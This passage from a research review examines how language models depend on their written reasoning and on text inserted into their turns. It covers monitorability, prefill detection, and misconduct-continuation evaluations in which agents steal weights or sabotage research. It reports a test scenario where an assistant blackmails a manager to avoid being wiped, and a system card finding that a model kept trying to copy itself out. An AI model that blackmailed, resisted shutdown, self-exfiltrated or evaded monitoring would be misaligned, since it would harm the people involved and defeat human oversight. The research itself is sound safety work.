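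The mistake test probably overstates how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning. The model writes the rest of the reasoning afresh, and on a hard question it might reach a different answer even without the planted error. Lanham and colleagues compared the new answers with the original ones, not with answers from a rerun without the error. Early answering largely avoids this problem because the model writes no new reasoning.

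### Larger models changed their answers less

Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes with a simpler measure, how often a model's answer after reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning. By this measure, dependence on the written reasoning rose with size and then fell. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six tasks, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't yet use reasoning well, since it improved their accuracy little or not at all.

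This measure is closely tied to accuracy. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without reasoning and a share b with it. It must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of them, and there its answer can't have changed. Therefore

share of changed answers ≤ 2 − a − b

For the largest model on ARC Easy, the limit is 8%. On AQuA, where the model was usually wrong, the formula sets no limit below 100%. A more accurate model has less room to change its answers, regardless of how it uses its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later paper on whether the size pattern holds for other models, alludes to this problem in its title.

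The limit matters less for judging whether the reasoning explains the answer, since a model that is right with or without the reasoning didn't need it. But the size comparison can't show how strongly existing text binds a model, because nobody gave the larger and smaller models misleading text.

It also does not show that larger models give more dishonest explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases in which a model switches its argument between logically equivalent questions, such as two versions of a question about which of two places lies further south. Frontier models were more faithful by this standard, especially those that think before answering. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. This test measures consistency, so a model could pass it without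 needing to write out its reasoning.

### What models can solve without writing

The 2023 result on filler no longer holds for the best models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics problems, which it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") came before the answer. Earlier research had found no such benefit in models released before 2024. The count contains no information about the problem, so the gain must come from computation that the model performs while processing the extra tokens.

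Researchers measure how well a model solves problems without written reasoning by its *time horizon*. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses 43 benchmarks from different fields, defines this as the time people typically need for a task that the model gets right half the time. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) put Opus 4.5's horizon for mathematics at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months across successive models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer frontier models can solve considerably harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning.

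Better prediction appears to be one of the causes. The usual measure of how well a base model predicts a text of n tokens is its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ], summed over all n tokens

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that lower perplexity in the base model improves its ability to reason without writing out the steps, as do some changes in architecture. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can later do without written reasoning. One architecture discussed there is the looped transformer, which passes its activations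 through the same layers several times and so does more computation for each token.

These findings complicate the view that better prediction binds a model more tightly to the text already written, which implies that editing the reasoning should change a stronger model's answer more. Pretraining can improve a model's use of earlier text, but it can also make some of that text unnecessary. Some texts state a problem and then give the answer without any working, and a model has to do the working internally to predict that answer well.

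Opus 4.5 could solve some problems without written reasoning, but that does not show it would ignore wrong reasoning if given some, because the test did not include any.

### Edited sentences and the model's own

Tests that edit a trace may also mislead because the edits don't fit. If a model ignores a planted sentence that seems out of place, researchers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on its reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore *resample*. They keep a trace up to a certain sentence, let the model write that sentence and everything after it again many times, and compare the outcomes. The importance of a sentence S is

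importance(S) = Σ P(a | S replaced) · log [ P(a | S replaced) / P(a | S kept) ], summed over all outcomes a

where the replacements are sentences by the same model with a clearly different meaning. The formula has the same form as the persuasion score for a context.

When a sentence is removed from a reasoning trace, the model often restates its idea a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues count how many times they must resample before the idea stays away, then measure its importance only in traces where it is completely absent. They tested four open reasoning models in an invented scenario where an AI assistant handling a company's email learns that a manager is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The assistant sometimes blackmails the manager. Statements about the assistant's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds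 of resampling, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. An answer can depend heavily on some parts of a trace and hardly at all on others, so a test that changes one sentence may miss the part that matters.

Macar and colleagues then inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. These were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. Such off-policy sentences usually had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

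The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued without reacting to 25% to 28% of the off-policy sentences and 11% of its own. It changed its plan after 62% to 65% of the off-policy sentences and 67% of its own. The pattern was partly reversed in mathematics, where the model didn't react to 32% of its own sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on the surrounding context. Their results therefore don't establish that a model's own words always influence it more than other text does.

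A model makes the same predictions from the same tokens no matter who wrote them, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of their wording. In one example, the handwritten sentence is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go almost anywhere. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", follows a far-fetched idea about how someone might interfere with the wipe and gives a reason to drop that idea. Some of the advantage may come from criticism that is more specific to the preceding text.

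If larger models are more likely to ignore sentences that don't fit, crude edits will make them look less dependent on their reasoning than they are. This objection applies to Lanham and colleagues' mistake test but not to their comparison of model sizes, which used no edits.

Another experiment shows that a trace can influence the answer even when it doesn't mention what shaped it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a professor. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of the trace, the first two, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, usually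 with a gradual rise. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the traces written with a hint.

The reasoning alone could lead the model to the same answer, so the model didn't just decide on an answer and add irrelevant reasoning. The hint's role is less clear, because any trace that ends in a wrong answer might lead the model to that answer again. Settling this would require a comparison with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

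### Does difficulty explain the difference?

One hypothesis that would reconcile many of these results is that a model depends on the written reasoning when it can't find the answer otherwise. A stronger model would then depend on it for fewer problems, but would still need it for the hardest ones.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model adds the evidence in the trace to what it can work out from the question alone. On the log-odds scale,

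log-odds with the trace = log-odds without it + push from the trace

A misleading trace with a push of −2 then has these effects:

| Log-odds without the trace | Accuracy without the trace | Accuracy with the misleading trace | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 |

The trace has equally strong influence in every row, but it lowers the score much more in the middle two. The same model could be in the first row for a school problem and in the third for a competition problem, so it would appear to depend very little on the trace in one experiment and heavily in the other. A weak model in the last row would also lose few points, because its score was low to begin with.

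Lanham and colleagues' addition problems are the most direct test because they vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of task the same. Each problem was a sum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with two or three digits. Written reasoning changed the answer less often on easier sums when model size was held fixed, and less often for larger models when the kind of sum was held fixed. The hypothesis predicts both results. But the test compares answers with and without reasoning, so it shows when models need the text, not whether they would follow an error in it.

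The evidence on errors comes from comparing separate experiments. Errors in school arithmetic barely hurt the largest models, and wrong running totals didn't hurt Qwen3 models that could think first. But wrong drafts of much harder competition problems did hurt most open models. This fits the hypothesis, though the tasks also differ in other ways, including how long and plausible the misleading text is.

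The result also depends on whether the model may keep writing after an edit. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it has little to rely on except the edited text. If it can continue, it can work through the problem again, and may solve even one that it could never solve without writing. In Tsui's experiments, Qwen3 models rarely corrected an error in their own turn with thinking off and usually did so with thinking on. An experiment that forces an immediate answer and one that allows more reasoning can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

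Difficulty doesn't explain every case. Larger Qwen3 models were more easily diverted by irrelevant thoughts than smaller ones, even on questions they had solved every time. Those questions may be easy only with a long trace, in which case the models did depend on what they wrote. But the smaller models presumably needed a trace at least as much, and they recovered from the irrelevant thoughts more often. The hypothesis also doesn't apply to questions with no single right answer, where an earlier reply can still narrow what a model writes.

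Training can also change how much the trace matters without changing the model's size. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information. For a given question, it equals the persuasion score averaged over the model's possible traces, with the model's average answer distribution as the baseline. The training made traces more relevant to the final answer, even when nobody had deliberately made the model's reasoning less informative beforehand. How much a model relies on its written reasoning therefore does not depend only on how hard it finds the problem.

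To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to compare models on problems that they solve equally often without written reasoning. For example, they might give a larger model harder sums than a smaller one, so that both score 50% unaided, and then insert an equally plausible error into each model's reasoning. If the larger model lost more accuracy, its answers would depend more on the text. If both lost the same amount, the larger model would seem less dependent on the text in ordinary tests because those tests are easier for it.

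## Whether models recognise and reject words they did not write

In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, sentences a model hadn't written did less to stop it than sentences of its own. One possible reason is that models can recognise text they didn't write, an ability Wang and colleagues call *prefill awareness*, and give it less weight. If this ability grows with capability, stronger models might disregard a prefix that weaker ones follow, and evaluators who rely on prefills would be measuring how models treat text they suspect isn't theirs. Some recent models can identify inserted text when asked, but they often abandon it without identifying it, and sometimes follow it even when they do identify it.

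### Recognising a passage and leaving it

A model that won't continue a description of a crime may be reacting to the crime, regardless of who wrote the description. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 such questions and seven paraphrases of each. For each of eight models, the researchers kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option all seven times, which left between 346 and 673 questions per model.

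The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer, as unfinished reasoning, as the opening of an answer or as a complete earlier turn. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text itself when told to argue for that side, so the style was roughly its own. After the model had continued the text, the researchers told it that someone might have tampered with its earlier text and asked it to answer immediately with "me" or "not me". GPT-5 separately judged whether the continuation had moved away from the inserted position, which counts as resistance.

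The detection score is

balanced accuracy = ½ · [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | own text)]

so a model that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on inserted reasoning. It never disowned text it had really produced, so the second term is 100% and the first must be about 35%. It missed nearly two-thirds of the insertions, yet it resisted 48.6% of them.

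The published shares imply that Opus 4.5 flagged and resisted the inserted reasoning in about 24% of trials, resisted without flagging in 25%, flagged but complied in 11%, and neither flagged nor resisted in 40%. It therefore resisted in roughly 69% of the trials it flagged and 38% of the others. Recognition may help a model resist, but the resistance may instead have caused the recognition, because the model gave its verdict after the continuation. By then it could see a contradiction, for example if the reasoning pointed to saltwater and it had answered "freshwater". In half of the cases where Opus 4.5 flagged an inserted earlier turn and explained why, it cited such a contradiction.

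When the inserted text was the opening of an answer, the pattern reversed, and Opus 4.5 more often flagged the text but followed it (28% of trials) than resisted it without flagging it (12%). Detection accuracy and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across all eight models, the three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument.

### What each reaction responds to

Wang and colleagues also inserted text that argued for the option a model already preferred. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher, depending on the model, when the text opposed that option than when it supported it. Much of this difference follows from how resistance is measured. A model that ignored the inserted text would give its usual answer, which counts as resistance when the text opposes that answer and as compliance when the text supports it. A further test gives better evidence that preferences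 matter, because Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions where its original preference had been more consistent, while its detection rate hardly changed.

Detection depended more on style, at least in Claude models. When other models reworded the passages without changing the argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 in Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 in Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 in Haiku 4.5. Rewording had almost no effect on resistance overall. In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the direction of the argument affected detection but rewording did not.

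Models detected inserted passages less often when the passages imitated their own writing more closely. The researchers showed each model five of its own untampered answers before it wrote the passages for insertion. Opus 4.5 then flagged 6% of the inserted reasoning, down from 34%, and none of the other passages. Sonnet 4.5's detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. Someone with samples of a model's writing can apparently remove most of the clues the model uses to detect insertions.

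Models that seem unable to detect anything may simply need a more obvious clue. The researchers had the passages reworded in absurd styles, with these detection rates across the three kinds of insertion:

| Model | Pirate dialect | Shouting in capitals | Internet baby talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
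| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has several hundred billion, so parameter count doesn't explain these differences. The odd style may also have prompted some models to play a role, in which case "me" would be part of the role.

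A model's own account of how it recognised a passage needs checking too. Opus 4.5's interface doesn't let outsiders write in its real reasoning channel, so the researchers put their text in a visible thinking block in its reply. When Opus 4.5 flagged this text, it cited the unusual structure 97% of the time. But the untampered answers that the paper prints for comparison contain the same kind of block, and Opus 4.5 flagged none of its untampered answers in the main test. The block alone therefore can't have been enough to make the model suspicious.

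### A forced word and a planted intention

A single inserted word has hardly any style that a model could use to tell whether it wrote the word. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models which word came to mind when they read an ordinary sentence. Lindsey then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered that it was an accident.

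A model could detect that it did not write "bread" by rereading the sentence and judging the word an unlikely reply, as an outsider could. Or it could use what it had computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of its own reply. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey kept the text the same and changed the earlier computation by adding a *concept vector* for the forced word while the model was processing the sentence. A concept vector is the pattern of internal activity when a model is about to talk about a word, minus the average pattern for 100 other words. With the vector added, the model claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

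Adding the vector later, during the user's question, had no similar effect, so extra activity about bread is not enough by itself to make a model more willing to accept the word as its own. Lindsey also measured how well the models could still copy out the sentence, to check whether the vector had overwritten what they read. The experiment shows that the earlier activity matters, but doesn't establish that this activity is a stored intention. The vector might have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the reply looked more natural. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between the model rereading the raw text and consulting a prediction it had already completed.

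The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models tested, and many of the others showed it more weakly. Each model's figure is its best result across many layers and injection strengths, with 50 sentence-word pairs per setting, so chance will have inflated some of them. The most effective layer in Opus 4.1 was slightly over halfway through the network. Two of Lindsey's other introspection tests depended on a layer about two-thirds of the way through, which suggests that models check their outputs with a separate, fairly narrow mechanism.

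A random word is also the easiest insertion for such a mechanism to detect. The internal signal of surprise that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe would be high at "bread", but lower for a fluent opening in the model's own style, which contains few improbable tokens. This may be why Opus 4.5 stopped noticing insertions when the writer had samples to imitate.

### Disowning a harmful answer

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models had just replied to a harmful request by continuing from a forced opening. Where the opening had changed whether a model refused, the models still described 25.3% of the answers as intended, on average.

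Some models disown nearly everything, so Nguyen and colleagues compare each model with its own behaviour when nobody has forced an opening:

recognition gap = P(claims the answer | no prefill) − P(claims the answer | prefill)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7% of the forced answers. The gap was small or negative in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Among larger models, it peaked at 8 billion parameters in Llama and 14 billion in Qwen3, and rose steadily with size only in Gemma 3.

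A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model can recognise its own writing. On these requests, the unforced answer is usually a refusal and the forced one is harmful, so a model that simply accepts refusals as its own and rejects anything harmful will also have a large gap. To test this, the researchers also forced harmless openings unrelated to the request. The gap then fell to within one point of zero for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, compared with 22 and 42 points for harmful openings. The two Gemma models tested had at least as large a gap with harmless openings, so they must have been responding to something other than harm, perhaps the openings' irrelevance.

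The models' explanations fit this account. About half of Llama's denials cited its policies, and about half of Gemma's cited a failure of its safety protocols. Nguyen and colleagues then edited the weights of six models to remove the *refusal direction*, a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap fell to within 6 points of zero in every model. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in the four smaller models, in one case by about as much, so part of the effect may come from a more general disruption of the models. But in Gemma 3 27B, the gap was 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction and 17.6 points after removing a random one.

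The wording of the question also changed the answers. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen3 models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had. Training models to correctly answer the question about intention widened the gap in all six trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but didn't improve their answers about tampering. The training also made most of the trained models more likely to follow a harmful opening.

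Models don't need to recognise that they didn't write a harmful text to resist it, either. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it objected to what the passage said, and treated it as a loaded question or as its own mistake. In one case it decided its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

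### Unprompted suspicion and misleading clues

In all these experiments, somebody asks the model about its earlier words, which ordinary users rarely do. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations from public datasets, mostly with text by another model, and simply told 14 models to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post on the same work by Africa, Souly and colleagues, likewise describes models' ability to recognise text they did not write as shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous. Models also seem to rarely notice changes to their reasoning traces, judging by the title of a 2025 post by Cywiński and colleagues, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (CoT stands for chain of thought).

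Two of the printed examples show that a model can recognise inserted text without acting on that knowledge. In a conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers inserted a reply about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue the conversation, it did not mention the reply. In a chatty exchange about local crime, it rated the probability at 85% for a formal, itemised reply written by GPT-4o-mini, but its own continuation copied the formal style. This copying is what the prediction view implies, though a selected example can't show how common it is.

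How well models detect and resist inserted text depends considerably on the prompt. Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the inserted reasoning on trivial preferences when asked the most helpful form of the question. Detection fell for every kind of insertion when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. Warning Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points. In tests with inserted earlier turns, the warning also raised the rate of false alarms on untampered conversations from 1% to 12%.

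Long records of work contain clues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs and hold conversations, then showed each model its own transcripts and those of other models and asked whether it had produced them. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored a balanced accuracy of 80% on the bug fixes and 52% on the conversations, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Some models were more likely to claim a transcript if the work had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed one bug fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done the work.

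When the testing software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages from a log, it attached hidden tags that the transcript viewer didn't show. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing them lowered its measured attribution rate on the chat logs from 34% to 10%. An evaluator who hadn't inspected the raw input would have credited the model with recognising a style that wasn't its own.

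### Starting a model in the middle of misconduct

These problems matter most for *misconduct-continuation evaluations*, a kind of safety test that depends on prefills. Each test gives a model a transcript in which the model appears to have already started doing something seriously wrong, and records whether it continues. An aligned model should stop, and ideally report what has happened.

Wang and colleagues built a test from 500 artificial transcripts of software agents committing misconduct such as stealing model weights, sabotaging research or reading data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly criticised them until they looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript just before one of its later acts of misconduct and had the tested model write the next message. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether that message continued the misconduct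 and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong. Wang and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues have since developed a similar test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026).

Newer models usually stopped instead of continuing. GPT-5.2 did so in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Size mattered less than release date. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in only 76% of cases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Haiku 4.5's more recent safety training. That explanation is a guess, because both models belong to the same generation, but greater size didn't lower the continuation rate in this comparison.

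Models openly admitted the earlier misconduct less often. When a model returns to its task without saying so, the user is left unaware that anything went wrong. Opus 4.5 admitted the misconduct in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, and most models did so in under 10%.

An earlier Anthropic result shows how strongly a model can be bound by what it appears to have already done. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (the safety report released with them), once Opus 4 believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself out of the company's systems, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as too much deference to a user who was, in these cases, a past instance of the model. Opus 4's ordinary training had done little to penalise the behaviour.

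The improvement since then is hard to interpret because a model might stop for the wrong reason. After the continuation, the researchers asked the models whether they had produced the earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Suppose a model takes a share q of the transcripts to be inserted. Its overall continuation rate is then

c = q · c(inserted) + (1 − q) · c(own)

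where c(inserted) is its rate on the transcripts it believes someone inserted and c(own) its rate on those it believes are its own. Only c(own) indicates what the model would do after really going wrong. If q is 88% and the overall rate is 8% (an invented figure), c(own) could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. A reassuring overall rate is therefore compatible with a model that usually continues misconduct it takes to be its own.

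However, the 88% may overstate recognition. Researchers can't easily get Opus 4.5 to commit serious misconduct on its own, so they have no genuine transcripts to measure false alarms with. A model that disowns anything disgraceful, whether or not it wrote it, would produce the same figure. In the bug-fixing test, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work along with everyone else's. The questions about ethics also showed that Opus 4.5 can abandon objectionable text while still regarding it as its own, so its low continuation rate might be genuine.

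Low rates of continuing the misconduct could also reflect a better understanding of what counts as misconduct, or a suspicion that the scenario is a test. Evaluators could check whether recognition explains the low rates by making the transcripts harder to recognise as another writer's work. On trivial preferences, showing the writer five samples of the tested model's answers almost eliminated detection. If the tested model labelled fewer misconduct transcripts as "not me" when they were in its own style, but continued them just as rarely, recognition would be an unlikely explanation for its good behaviour.

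### Capability or one developer's training?

The conversations with one replaced turn give the fairest comparison between models because every model reads the same text. Each model rated the probability that a given turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns. The score below is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one, so a model that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. Each row lists older or smaller models first.

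| Developer | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.52, Sonnet 4 0.71, Sonnet 4.5 0.76, Opus 4.5 0.75, Opus 4.6 0.80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 0.43, GPT-4o-mini 0.36, GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, GPT-5.2 0.66 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.66, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B 0.51, Llama 3.1 70B 0.58 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B 0.60 |

Newer Anthropic and OpenAI models do better than older ones, and the larger Llama model does better than the smaller one, as one would expect if recognition improves with capability. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's four newest models take the top four places. The OpenAI models that scored below 0.5 judged the replacement turns less suspicious than the originals, perhaps because the replacements read more like a normal chatbot's replies.

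This test measures how well a model spots a turn that differs from the rest. The tested models didn't write the original turns either, so a high score doesn't show that a model recognises its own work. The test with trivial preferences comes closer to showing this, but each model had its own set of questions, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing models directly. Still, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the inserted reasoning and the more capable Opus 4.5 only about 35%, the opposite of what we would expect if the result depended on skill alone.

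Anthropic's training could explain its models' lead. Lindsey writes that Claude models are trained to resist prefills and have become reasonably good at noticing output that is out of character. Lindsey also compared released models with versions built from the same pretrained models but post-trained differently, to avoid refusals. For some older models, the alternative version did better on tests of introspection, so post-training must have changed either the ability to introspect or how readily the models showed it.

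The evidence from open models suggests that recognition requires some minimum of skill, since the recognition gap appeared only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Beyond that, greater size seems to help only in some families. Newer Claude models should be the best test of whether recognition keeps rising, but they do not accept prefilled answers, so outsiders can test them only by tampering with complete earlier turns. Opus 4.5 noticed this kind of tampering least often, in 9% of cases.

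## Using a prefix to steer a model, and training models to leave a bad one

People also insert text into a model's turn for good reasons. Programmers do it to set the format of an answer, make a model think for longer or remind it of a rule, and auditors do it to bring out knowledge that a model withholds. These uses all depend on the model following words it didn't write, the same tendency that attackers exploit. Developers can train models to abandon flawed openings, and on harmful requests this training has changed behaviour more than differences in model size have. It is harder to train a model to abandon bad openings and still accept good ones.

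### Fixing the form of an answer

No published comparison seems to show whether a prefill that sets the output format, such as the opening of a JSON record, works better in larger or smaller models. Anthropic says its newer models rarely need such prefills, so more capable models seem to need them less, though prefills may still affect them just as much.

The closest measurement comes from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), which used 500 prompts with constraints that software can check, such as avoiding commas. A helper model restated the constraints as a reminder, which the researchers reworded to begin "I should ensure" and put at the start of the reasoning trace. The share of answers that met every constraint rose by 5.7, 5.0 and 6.7 percentage points in R1-Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by 3.0 points in QwQ-32B, which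 follows instructions better to begin with. In the largest R1-Qwen model, a reminder in the reasoning trace beat one in the user's message by only 1.9 points, so most of the benefit came from reminding the model at all.

### Guidance inside the reasoning

The same method works for other kinds of guidance. Software watches the trace r as the model writes it and applies a rule:

if r ends with a trigger string, continue from r + v; otherwise, leave r alone

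Here v is the guidance. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait". Guidance worked best at the very start and less well in the middle or at the end. Similarly, irrelevant thoughts harmed many models most when they came first.

One test gave models a task and a block of data that contained an unrelated instruction, which they were supposed to ignore. The inserted sentence told the model to follow only the instructions in the task block. The last column is calculated from the other two.

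| Model | Ignored the instruction, ordinary prompt | With the inserted sentence | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 8% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 7% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 12% |

The largest R1-Qwen model benefited most, whether or not the prompt already contained a reminder. The smallest model probably scored high at the start because it was too weak to carry out the stray instruction, and so appeared to ignore it.

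The R1-Qwen models refused less than 20% of harmful requests. A bland sentence in which the model describes itself as helpful, respectful and honest raised that by about 40 percentage points at all three sizes. The two larger models remained almost as willing to answer harmless questions, but the smallest became noticeably less willing. A longer safety text made the 32-billion-parameter model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Addressing the model as "you" instead of writing as "I" made little difference, so the guidance didn't have to sound like the model's own thinking.

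### Borrowing another model's reasoning

A guiding prefix can also come from another model. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made R1-Distill models continue reasoning begun by the weakest or the strongest model in the family. For 313 harmful requests, they used the first 200 words of that model's reasoning. The table gives the share of safe answers and the accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

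| Parameters (billions) | Safe: no opening | Weak opening | Strong opening | Maths: no opening | Weak opening | Strong opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 92.2% |
| 14 | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% | 86.4% | 82.6% | 92.4% |
| 32 | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% | 89.8% | 82.8% | 92.4% |

The weak opening hurt the larger models more. In mathematics, they lost more points, kept a smaller share of their accuracy and had a larger drop in odds. In safety, they also lost more points and had a larger drop in odds, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell below the 14-billion one. The strong opening helped the smallest model most.

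An opening thus seems to pull a model towards the level of whoever wrote it, as the prediction view implies. A large model has more to lose from a small model's opening, and a small model has more to gain from a large model's. The newer Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave safe answers to 95.2% of the requests unaided, but the "strong" opening lowered that to 84.4% because the model that wrote it was less safe than Qwen3-4B-Thinking. As models improve, the same openings will help less and may start to hurt. One reservation about the mathematics results is that a strong opening may contain much of the solution, which would explain why all four models scored within about a point of each other.

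### Making a model think again

A reasoning model stops thinking by writing a closing marker. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced that marker with "Wait" whenever their model produced it. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57% and then levelled off. Replacing the marker too many times could send the model into loops.

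The AIME set has 30 problems, so the gain is two problems. When the researchers intervened twice, the model solved one more problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word. On 500 easier problems, accuracy with "Wait" stayed at 93.0%.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried the word on further models, adding it after a complete response:

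| Model | AIME accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers the first "Wait" left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

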